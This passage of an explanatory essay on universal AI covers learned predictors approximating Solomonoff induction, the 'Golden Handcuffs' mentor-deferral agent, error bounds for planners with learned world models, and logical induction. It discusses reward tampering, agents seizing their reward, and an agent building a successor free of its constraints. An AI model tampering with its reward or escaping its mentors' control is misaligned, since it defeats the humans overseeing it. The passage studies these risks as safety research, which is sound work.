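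Aslanides used the same software to reproduce Leike and Hutter's result about bad priors. The agent started with a strong belief that the squares next to it were traps where it would lose 5 points of reward per cycle forever. It lost only 1 point per cycle by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps.

One experiment is a reason for some caution about these small demonstrations. In it, the reward-maximizing agent collected less reward than two agents that sought unlikely percepts instead of reward. Aslanides could not explain this, even after giving the reward maximizer more search, and did not rule out a programming error.

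### Successors

Later work has kept AIXI's two-part structure but changed the method used in each part. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines a theoretical agent called Self-AIXI, which relies on predicting its own behavior instead of on AIXI's exhaustive search.

Other researchers use large language models to supply the model of the environment. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues have a language model write the environment's rules as a Python program. A planner can run this program with far less computation than it would need to query the language model at every step. In *WorldLLM* (2025), a language model uses hypotheses written in plain English to predict what will happen in a simulated environment. A second language model proposes better hypotheses, and the system explores to gather evidence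 for choosing between them. Neither system strictly approximates AIXI, but both provide a model of the environment, as context-tree weighting did for Veness and colleagues.

A 2026 proposal called MC-AIXI-LLM came up in a discussion of the launch of AIXI Labs, an organization that studies AI risk using variants of AIXI. A commenter suggested repeating the 2011 work with a language model that generates the agent's possible actions and writes the programs that define its reward. A reply on behalf of AIXI Labs said that they already had a name for basically this idea. It is unclear from the exchange whether the language model would also replace the context trees as the model of the world. The exchange includes no results, and there seems to be no published experiment under the name MC-AIXI-LLM.

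If someone does build an agent with a language model as its world model, the 2011 test results will be a poor guide to its safety. The agent tested then used a context tree, which has no information about an action until the agent has tried it. A language model is trained on text about cameras, passwords and people who cheat on tests, so it could represent a way of tampering with the reward before the agent had tried one.

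## Learned predictors in place of the universal mixture

The context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW can learn only patterns in the recent past. A neural network can learn a much wider range of patterns, so it may come closer to Solomonoff's universal mixture. But it will still make errors that the exact mixture would not, and the strongest safety guarantees for universal agents assume the exact mixture. How these errors affect the guarantees depends on where the errors occur.

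### Training on random programs

Suppose three quarters of the coins in a bag always land heads and the rest are fair. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it a few times and shows a network the results, but never says which kind of coin it was. Before each toss, the network assigns a probability to heads and to tails. Its log loss for the toss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the result that came up.

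Of the sequences that start with two heads, 25 in 26 continue with a third. To minimize its average log loss, the network must therefore give heads a probability of 25/26, or about 96 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because two heads raise the probability of a trick coin from 75 to 92 per cent. By matching frequencies in the data, the network learns to predict like a weighted mixture of the two kinds of coin, although nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

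Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated the training data with computer programs instead of coins. If a universal machine runs random bits as its program, the probability of each program equals its weight in Solomonoff's mixture. A network that learns to predict the machine's output is therefore learning that mixture.

The experiments needed finite limits, so random programs in a language with seven instructions ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that a network's predictions converge to a normalized version of the mixture if these limits keep growing, the data are unlimited, the network can represent the mixture, and training finds that representation. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

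They also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads one symbol at a time) both matched it. Nobody can compute the ideal score for the random programs, but every network did better than a loose bound based on the lengths of the programs that produced the data, and larger networks generally did better. Transformers trained only on random programs also gained a little accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

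The Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Solomonoff's mixture was attractive because its bound covers an infinite sequence. These networks lack that property, even where they match the optimum on shorter sequences.

Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed the odds of sampling each program so that interesting ones came up 137 times as often. They proved that the result is still a universal mixture under mild conditions, chiefly that every program keeps some chance of being sampled. Changing the odds amounts to changing the universal machine, and Leike and Hutter showed with their bad priors that the choice of machine can determine what an agent does. So whoever picks the training programs for an agent's world model also influences how the agent will act.

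### A small average error can hide a large one

A 2026 review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues named imperfect training as an open problem for this approach. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, take it up. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ the trained network. The training error $\eta$ is the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss over a whole sequence exceeds the mixture's:

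$$\eta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

It can't be negative, because no predictor has a lower expected loss than $\xi$ on sequences drawn from $\xi$.

The network's total squared error, averaged over all environments by their weights, exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta\ln 2$ (about $0.69\,\eta$), so the network still predicts well on average. But for a single environment with weight $w$, the error can grow by an amount of order $\eta/w$.

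Suppose an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, always prints the same sequence, and its opening is so distinctive that the mixture also gives that opening a probability of about $2^{-20}$. The mixture's squared errors in this environment add up to at most $20\ln 2$, or about 14, counting the error on both symbols. Take a predictor that agrees with the mixture except that, after this opening, it gives each of the next 1,048 symbols a probability of 1/2. Each of these predictions adds at most 1 bit of loss, and only in the one sequence in a million that starts this way, so the training error is less than 0.001 bits. But in the environment itself, the predictor makes all 1,048 of these predictions, and its squared errors add up to at least 524.

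In a universal mixture, $1/w$ is about $2^K$, where $K$ is the length of the environment's shortest program. The possible penalty is then of order $\eta\,2^K$, and Li and Teng prove that it can be this large for infinitely many computable environments. Solomonoff's guarantee covered every computable environment with an error proportional to $K$. The guarantee for a network is practically useless for complex environments, because no achievable $\eta$ makes $\eta\,2^K$ small when $K = 1{,}000$.

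The proof places the errors where they do the most harm. It gives no reason to think ordinary training would put them there, but it shows that a low average loss cannot rule this out. Li and Teng propose giving an important family of tasks a fixed share $\lambda$ of the training data, which reduces the possible penalty for the family as a whole to order $\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. For example, giving it a tenth of the data would limit the penalty to about ten times $\eta$, plus a term that depends only on $\lambda$.

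### Golden Handcuffs

The penalty is more serious when an agent acts on the predictions, especially if its safety depends on them. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that plans with the exact universal mixture and, like BoMAI, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that the agent leaves certain first steps to the mentor.

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Nobody ever gives this reward. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. If an action has a probability $p$ of leading to $-L$ in every later cycle, its value is at most

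$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p$$

Here the value is a weighted average of future rewards, in which each cycle counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Suppose $L$ is 999, ordinary work yields a reward of 0.6 per cycle, and the agent could hold a piece of paper in front of the camera that reads its reward. Even if success would raise its reward to 1 forever, the agent will not try this if $p$ exceeds 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

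In each cycle $t$, unless a mentor is already in control, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ cycles. This is how the agent explores.
2. Otherwise, the agent calculates the highest value that any policy could achieve under the mixture. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
3. If the value is above −1, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

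The second step is mentor deferral, where an agent hands control to a trusted policy when its own expected value is too low. By the formula above, this value has fallen to −1 by the time the probability of permanent disaster reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 1 in 500 for $L = 999$.

A universal mixture gives new events a probability of disaster automatically. For any event $E$ that a program can recognize, the mixture contains hypotheses on which the world carries on as usual until $E$ first happens, and every reward after that is $-L$. These hypotheses fit the past as well as the ordinary ones do. They only need some extra bits to describe $E$, so their combined weight is smaller by a factor of roughly $2^{K(E)}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognizes $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

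$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

the optimizing part of the agent never brings about $E$ before a mentor has. The constant $C$ depends on the universal machine but not on the event. Nobody has to list the forbidden events, because the guarantee covers every event with a short enough description.

This uses the effect behind Leike and Hutter's bad priors, where the hypothesis that moving leads to permanent punishment kept AIXI in one place for no good reason. In this case designers want such hypotheses to influence the agent, and a mentor can still show it that an action is harmless. A more cautious agent needs more examples. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, mentors must bring the event about at least 36 times before the optimizing part of the agent may do so.

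### How often the agent defers, and what the proof assumes

The expected number of cycles in which the value is −1 or less, over the agent's infinite lifetime, is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the weight of the true environment. The bound is finite because the agent never actually sees a negative reward and becomes more and more confident that none is coming soon. It can still be a large number. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99 and $w_\mu$ be $2^{-100}$. To cover events for which $K(E)+C$ is 10 bits, $L$ must be 1,024, and the bound is about 7 million cycles. For 30 bits, it is about 7 trillion.

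Mentors spend on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ of the first $T$ cycles exploring, a share that shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mentor has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over at cycle one million and then stays for about 230 cycles, so mentors still choose about 70 per cent of the actions. By cycle one trillion, their share has fallen to about 4 per cent. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor in almost all cycles, so its caution doesn't make it useless.

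The proofs assume that the true environment is in the mixture and that its rewards are never negative. To conclude that the agent will avoid a catastrophe, we must also assume that no mentor would cause it, even when a mentor takes over in a situation that the agent's actions created. The catastrophe must have a short description, too. "The door has opened" may have one, but it is much less clear that "people have lost control of the agent" does.

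The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad. It may be unable to reach outcomes that require superhuman skill, because its mentors could never reach them. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor may be unable to prevent this.

This agent reverses the conclusion that a reward maximizer will seize its reward, at least for ways of seizing it that have a short description and that no mentor has used. The reversal comes from a different design rather than a more realistic account of computation, since the agent is as uncomputable as AIXI. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that existing machine learning techniques might one day approximate it.

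### When a planner relies on a trained network

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, asks which guarantees would survive if a learned predictor replaced the universal mixture. Interaction adds a difficulty, because an agent's actions determine which predictions it needs. A network may predict well in the situations that appeared in its training data but badly in those the agent will enter. Coverage is how often the situations the agent will enter appeared in that data.

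Suppose a behavior policy $\beta$ acts for a fixed number of cycles and the network learns from the resulting histories. The training error $\eta$ is again the network's extra log loss compared with the mixture, but it now counts only predictions of percepts in the situations $\beta$ reaches. If $\beta$ never takes a particular action, the network can predict any percepts after that action without increasing $\eta$.

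The agent will follow some other policy $\pi$. For every history and next action, Suwandi compares how often $\pi$ would get there with how often $\beta$ does. The coverage ratio $\kappa$ is the largest such ratio:

$$\kappa = \max_{h,a}\;\frac{\text{probability of reaching } (h,a) \text{ under } \pi}{\text{probability of reaching } (h,a) \text{ under } \beta}$$

Both probabilities assume that percepts come from the ideal mixture. If $\pi$ always starts with an action that $\beta$ chose in 1 per cent of episodes, and the two policies agree after that, $\kappa$ is 100. An error that added 0.001 bits to the training loss could then add 0.1 bits when the agent follows $\pi$.

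Suppose the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the policy that looks best according to the network. Compared with the policy that is best under the ideal mixture, it loses at most

$$\sqrt{2\ln 2\;\kappa\,\eta}$$

provided that $\kappa$ is large enough to cover both policies. With $\kappa = 100$ and $\eta = 10^{-5}$, the loss is at most 0.037. The ideal agent's expected reward is therefore only slightly weakened if coverage is good.

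If either policy might take an action that never appears in the data, $\kappa$ is infinite and this bound is useless. Suwandi therefore proves a second bound, which sets aside all the branches where the ratio exceeds some limit $c$. If a policy enters one of them with probability $\delta$, the network's estimate of that policy's value is off by at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\; c\,\eta}$$

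For $\delta = 0.02$, $c = 100$ and $\eta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 0.039. A small chance of entering an unfamiliar situation therefore does limited damage to the average, though that may not be reassuring if the damage is irreversible.

### Rare tasks and rare actions

Li and Teng's penalty for rare environments gets worse when the agent also takes rare actions. In the example with the distinctive opening, suppose the agent then always takes an action that $\beta$ takes in 1 per cent of episodes, and the bad predictions concern only this action. They affect the training loss 100 times less often, so the same training error of 0.001 bits allows about 105,000 bad predictions instead of 1,048.

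Suwandi proves that, within a single universal mixture, the additional prediction error can be of order

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K}$$

for infinitely many computable environments. The two kinds of rarity do not always multiply. They do so when the agent's observations have already identified the environment by the time it makes the bad predictions. If all environments look alike up to that point, the factor $2^K$ disappears, because data from the common environments also show what happens there.

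Making the predictor computable does not by itself remove the penalty. An episode with finitely many cycles, actions and percepts has finitely many histories, so we can round all the predictor's probabilities to nearby fractions and store them in a table, which any computer with enough memory can use. Suwandi shows that, with fine enough rounding, the guaranteed penalty shrinks by at most a factor of four.

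The table can be enormous. With two actions, two percepts and 20 cycles, there are already about a trillion complete histories. Suwandi uses a different table for each environment and sets no limit on its size, so it is an open question whether a limit on memory or running time, or a particular training method, would rule out the worst cases.

For any computable predictor, unlike the universal mixture, someone can write a program that keeps printing whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability, or nearly so. The mixture gives this program positive weight, so the predictor's training error keeps growing with the length of the sequence. No single computable predictor can therefore stay within a fixed $\eta$ of the mixture forever.

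### The one sequence on which the model is wrong

One of Suwandi's examples shows how a planner can turn a tiny training error into a large loss. An agent takes 20 actions, each either 0 or 1, and then receives a single reward of 0 or 1. For every sequence except one, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2, and the model predicts this correctly. The exception is the sequence of 20 zeros, for which the true probability is 1/4 but the model predicts 3/4.

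The training data come from choosing every action with a coin toss, so twenty zeros come up about once in a million episodes. The training error is

$$\eta = 2^{-20}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 \approx 7.6\times 10^{-7}\ \text{bits}$$

The predicted reward is 0.75 for twenty zeros and 0.5 for every other sequence, so a planner that compares all the sequences always picks the zeros. The planner's true expected reward is 0.25 instead of 0.5, a loss of a quarter of the reward range. The coverage ratio is $2^{20}$, which makes $\kappa\eta$ about 0.79 and the bound on the loss about 1.05. Because no loss can exceed 1, this bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

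If the model had underestimated the zeros instead, the planner would have lost nothing, because it would have picked another sequence. Planning selects for errors that make an action look better than it is. Minimax search selected for similar errors in the games where looking further ahead made play worse. More data would help only slowly, since a million random episodes have a 39 per cent chance of missing the sequence. A preference for simplicity would not help, because "twenty zeros" is a very simple description.

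This also bears on reward intervention. AIXI held up the piece of paper because it had weighed two hypotheses about where its reward came from. A planner with a learned model might do so merely because the data contained no such action and the model happened to overestimate its reward. Whether the agent will tamper now depends on what the network learned, so we can be less confident either that it will or that it won't.

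### Agreeing on when to defer is not enough

Golden Handcuffs depends on comparing a value with a threshold, and a network may get this value wrong. Rewards now range from $-L$ to 1, so if the earlier bound on the error in a policy's value is $b$, the value can be off by up to $(L+1)\,b$. If an approximate agent raises its threshold by this amount, it is guaranteed to defer whenever the ideal agent would. With $L = 999$ and $b = 0.01$, the threshold rises from −1 to 9, and the agent would always defer because no value can exceed 1.

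For this cautious rule to leave the agent any freedom, $b$ must be less than $2/(L+1)$. If $\kappa$ covers every policy the agent considers, $\kappa\eta$ must therefore be below about $10^{-5}$ bits for $L = 999$, and below about $10^{-17}$ bits for $L = 2^{30}$, which covers the 30-bit events. The large imagined loss that makes the ideal agent cautious also makes the decision to defer very sensitive to error. Suwandi warns against concluding that a larger $L$ makes a real agent less safe, because $L$ also changes the agent's values and its choice of policy.

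Deferral matters most in unusual situations, where the error can be largest. If a history has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the training data, the training error from that point on can be 10,000 times the average for a whole episode.

Another of Suwandi's examples shows that even perfect agreement about when to defer would not be enough. The agent acts once and faces one of two equally likely tasks. In the first task, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Under the ideal mixture, both actions have a value of 0.5, and the ideal agent breaks the tie by choosing action 0. The network predicts 0.5 for action 0 but 0.51 for action 1, so the learned agent chooses action 1. If the training data contain both actions equally often, this is a training error of only 0.00014 bits.

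If both agents are set to defer when their expected reward is 0 or less, neither defers. In the first task, the ideal agent never fails and the learned agent always fails. Reducing the training error doesn't help, because even a slight advantage for action 1 leads to the same choice.

In the example's second task, the results are reversed, and on average both agents fail half the time. The ideal agent does well in the first task only because of how it happens to break ties. Suwandi also says that the example does not refute Golden Handcuffs, whose guarantee concerns unprecedented events and requires further assumptions. But the example does show that a test of an approximate agent should cover more than whether it defers at the right moments. The actions it takes between deferrals also need a guarantee, and no one has yet proved one for an agent with a learned model.

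Suwandi's results apply to episodes of fixed length and to predictors whose probabilities add up to 1. Golden Handcuffs runs forever, and its universal mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1, so the results do not directly apply to it. Suwandi's results also take $\eta$ and $\kappa$ as given. $\eta$ cannot be determined from a measured training loss, because that loss comes from a finite sample and nobody can compute the ideal mixture's loss for comparison. Suwandi's paper and Li and Teng's are both preprints from October 2026, and neither reports experiments with trained networks. Li and Teng say they used AI tools to draft all their proofs and then checked them. For now, I would rely more on the small examples, which anyone can verify by hand, than on the general theorems.

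### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI treats its actions as given and predicts only percepts, whereas a network trained on transcripts, as language models are, usually predicts both. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI they call joint AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict the whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence.

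In the joint mixture over actions and percepts, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the environment worse. Suppose there are two possible actions and every percept copies the last action. Hypothesis A predicts every percept correctly but gives each action a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis B predicts every action correctly but gives the right percept a probability of only 0.6. AIXI's own mixture updates their weights on percepts alone, so A gains on B in every cycle. In the joint mixture, A gives each observed pair of action and percept a probability of 0.5, while B gives it 0.6. After ten cycles, B's weight relative to A's has grown by a factor of about 6.

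In the full mixture, a program that combined the strengths of A and B would soon overtake both, provided that some program can predict the actions. There may be no such program, because AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and prove that for some sequence of actions the joint mixture never reliably learns that percepts copy actions. Normalizing the mixture solves the problem for all deterministic environments, but it is not known whether this works for environments that involve chance.

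The result does not show that joint AIXI would fail in practice, because the agent chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter leave that question open. The more modest lesson for a network trained on transcripts is that skill at predicting whole conversations does not establish that it has learned how the world responds to actions. Suwandi notes that the assumption about $\eta$ requires it to have learned this.

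Several researchers have tried to make the agent able to predict its own behavior. Reflective AIXI uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, and it can predict its own policy. One such oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that the model still assumes unlimited computation. Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment and assumes that the two are independent.

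Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also study universal agents that predict their own actions, as part of a framework for multi-agent learning. The presence of other agents makes it hard to maintain AIXI's separation of agent and environment. For example, to predict the trader who reads its code, an agent has to account for its own behavior. Suwandi's bounds do not cover this case because they assume that the agent's policy is separate from its model of the world.

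## Logical induction: giving up logical omniscience

The bounds for learned predictors compare a network with a universal mixture, which is logically omniscient. Logical induction replaces this standard with one for a reasoner that has not finished its calculations.

### Why probability requires logical omniscience

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have checked it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but nobody has proved it. A mathematician might reasonably give it a probability of 0.95.

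This may well violate the laws of probability, which also kept the delivery robot from treating its ticket number as probably prime. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so anything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic is as certain as the axioms. The conjecture therefore has probability 1 if the axioms imply it and 0 if they refute it, although nobody has found a proof either way. The mathematician can assign it 0.95 only if the axioms leave it undecided, and she doesn't know whether they do.

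*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example without this loophole, the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. A calculation settles the claim, so the only permissible probabilities are 0 and 1. Yet 10 per cent is the sensible probability for someone who has not done the calculation.

The usual defence of the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A person who says there is a 10 per cent chance that the digit is a 7 does accept one if it is a 7. A bookmaker who has worked out the digit can pay them 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Losing money for that reason is hardly a sign of irrationality.

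### Earlier repairs

The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed weaker laws for limited reasoners. He later used the term "dynamic probabilities" for estimates that change as a person thinks, without any new observation. Russell and Subramanian credit him with separating perfect, or "type I", rationality from "type II" rationality, which takes into account the time and effort of thinking. He considered a chess program as one application.

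In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule about implication only once a person has worked out that A implies B. This allows a probability of 10 per cent for the digit of π, but it also allows 60 per cent.

Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through the history of science. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it. Because they were already certain of the anomaly, updating on it by Bayes' rule could not raise the theory's probability. Garber suggested that physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the anomaly, and he assigned probabilities to such facts. His reasoner still had to know every truth of elementary logic.

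In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what coherent probabilities for all the sentences of a formal language would look like. In 2004, he proposed that a limited reasoner should assign probabilities to a small set of sentences at a time and be coherent only within that set.

Most of these repairs relax the old laws but do not explain how a reasoner should arrive at 10 per cent, or how it could notice a pattern among statements it cannot yet prove.

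### Prices and traders

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 0.6. The reasoner sets new prices every day and must buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. On day $n$, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

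A trader is a program that places orders based on the prices so far. Its running time on day $n$ may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

We judge a trader by what its holdings would be worth in each world that the published theorems do not yet rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and that no efficient trader can exploit.

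Suppose the price of a share in some sentence stays at 60 cents, the sentence's proof appears on day 20, and a trader buys one share every day.

| Day | Total paid | Net worth if the sentence is true | Net worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.00 | +$4.00 | −$6.00 |
| 19 | $11.40 | +$7.60 | −$11.40 |
| 20 | $12.00 | +$8.00 | ruled out |
| 100 | $60.00 | +$40.00 | ruled out |
| 1,000 | $600.00 | +$400.00 | ruled out |

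The trader never risks more than $11.40, and from day 20 it gains 40 cents a day forever. A reasoner that leaves the price at 60 cents is therefore not a logical inductor. If the proof never appeared, the trader's possible loss would also grow without limit, and buying every day would not count as exploitation.

A trader can also profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If a share of the sentence costs 60 cents and a share of its negation costs 50, a trader that sells one of each receives $1.10 and will owe exactly $1. By repeating this trade daily at the same prices, it gains 10 cents a day even if nobody ever proves or disproves the sentence.

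A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because some sentences refer to their own price, such as "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." That sentence is true and worth buying at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth selling at any other price. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at every possible price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can choose that price.

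### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm makes a numbered list of all the efficient traders.

1. On day $n$, it lets the first $n$ traders on the list place orders.
2. It runs each trader in many copies, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales back any order that could push a copy's losses beyond its budget in some world that is still possible.
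3. It multiplies the orders of trader $k$'s copy with budget $b$ by $2^{-k-b}$ and adds everything up into one combined order.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

Continuity guarantees that such prices exist. Suppose there are two traders and one sentence to trade on. At price $p$, the first trader wants to buy $0.8 - p$ shares and the second $0.4 - p$, where a negative number means selling. If the first trader's orders count twice as much, the orders cancel out at about 67 cents, the weighted average of 80 and 40 cents.

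To see why no trader can exploit these prices, add up the most that all the copies together can lose:

$$\sum_{k\ge 1}\sum_{b\ge 1}2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$$

Step 4 limits the combined trader's total gain to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Suppose trader 3 never risks more than $5. Then its copy with a $5 budget can make all the same trades, and the combined trader receives 1/256 of that copy's winnings. If those winnings exceeded 256 × $3 = $768, the combined trader would be more than $1 ahead even if the other copies lost their full $2. So trader 3 can win at most $768 from the day it starts trading.

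### What a logical inductor learns

The prices of a logical inductor converge, because a price that kept moving up and down would let a trader buy low and sell high forever. The inductor becomes logically omniscient only in the limit of infinitely many days, where provable sentences are priced at $1, refutable ones at $0, and the prices of all the others obey the laws of probability.

The more useful theorems concern a logical inductor's beliefs about claims that have not yet been proved. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though no single proof covers all inputs, and suppose its output on input $n$ takes $2^n$ days to compute. For input 50, that is about three trillion years. A logical inductor still learns the pattern. For all large enough $n$, it gives a probability close to 1 by day $n$ to the claim that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare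 this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Even if a logical inductor cannot tell which of three numbers a program will print, the probabilities it assigns to them will add up to about 1. For digits far along in π, the probability it assigns to a 7 approaches 10 per cent, provided those digits are hard to predict.

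Logical inductors are also well calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences in a sequence to which an inductor gives a probability of about 80 per cent, the share that are true converges to about 80 per cent if it converges at all. It may not converge if, for example, the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each group is entirely true or entirely false in a way nobody can predict. A reasoner should then assign each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. If the groups turn out false, true, false and true, 9 per cent of the sentences so far are true after the third group and 91 per cent after the fourth. The reasoner looks badly calibrated both times, although it could not have done better.

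The self-trust theorem shows that a logical inductor comes to defer to its own later probabilities. Suppose it now assigns a sentence a probability of 60%. Conditional on its probability being above 90% a year from now, it assigns the sentence a probability of about 90% or more today. It also cannot expect its probability to rise on average, because if it did, it would already have raised that probability.

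### No useful speed limit

These guarantees all concern what happens eventually. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and the sequence of prices would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on the particular day an agent has to decide.

There is also no general formula for how long to wait. If a program could calculate, for every sentence, a day after which the price stays within 10 cents of its limit, the price on that day would separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones. Logicians have proved that no program can separate them.

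The algorithm is also extremely slow. If it tries out prices for just 20 sentences, to the nearest cent, each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task requires. So we can't use it to argue that a system with a certain amount of hardware is too weak to be dangerous.

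### Five dollars or ten

A logical inductor only assigns probabilities. To act on them, an agent has to know what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain this difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about.

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, wants only money, and knows its own program. It searches for a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. If it finds a proof, it takes the $5; otherwise, it takes the $10.

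The agent takes the $5 because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "If P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose C is provable. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of C is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false assumption implies anything.
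3. So if C is provable, C is true. The agent's own axioms are enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, C is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

More time to think doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

An agent that acts on a logical inductor's probabilities has a similar problem, which Garrabrant described in 2017. Suppose the agent takes whichever bill has the higher expected value, conditional on taking it. Traders can bet that taking the $10 leads to nothing, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. If they push the estimated value of the $10 bill below $5, the agent takes the $5 and the bets are cancelled. The traders lose nothing and can repeat this the next day. Nobody can profit from correcting the mistake, so the market never corrects it.

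One remedy is forced exploration, where the agent sometimes acts at random and cannot predict when. If it picks a bill at random in one round out of 100, then on average it takes the $10 at least 50 times in 10,000 rounds, and the pessimistic traders lose money each time. Once it has learned to take the $10, exploration costs it only 2.5 cents per round on average.

But exploration shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it acts on purpose. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. If the applicant steals only at random, the theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. But the interviewer won't hire an applicant whose program makes stealing a policy.

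### Troll Bridge

Researchers at MIRI devised a harder case called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses as an experiment, in which case the agent gets −10. However much the agent explores, it sees only explosions, so it learns that crossing is worth −10 and never crosses on purpose. If it did, it would get 10 every time.

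Giving up exploration does not solve the problem. In another version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's axioms are inconsistent. Let B be the claim "If the agent crosses, the bridge blows up." Suppose the agent has proved B. It would then cross only if it had also proved that crossing is worthwhile, which would make its axioms inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove B, so it never crosses, even though its axioms are consistent and the bridge is safe.

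An agent outside its environment, like AIXI, cannot face either puzzle, because its environment contains no facts about how the agent reasons. Both puzzles arise when an agent has to reason about its own decision, and dropping logical omniscience does not remove them.

### An auction of promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids probabilities for actions the agent doesn't take. The agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and for each one it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. Each recommends an option and promises a reward.

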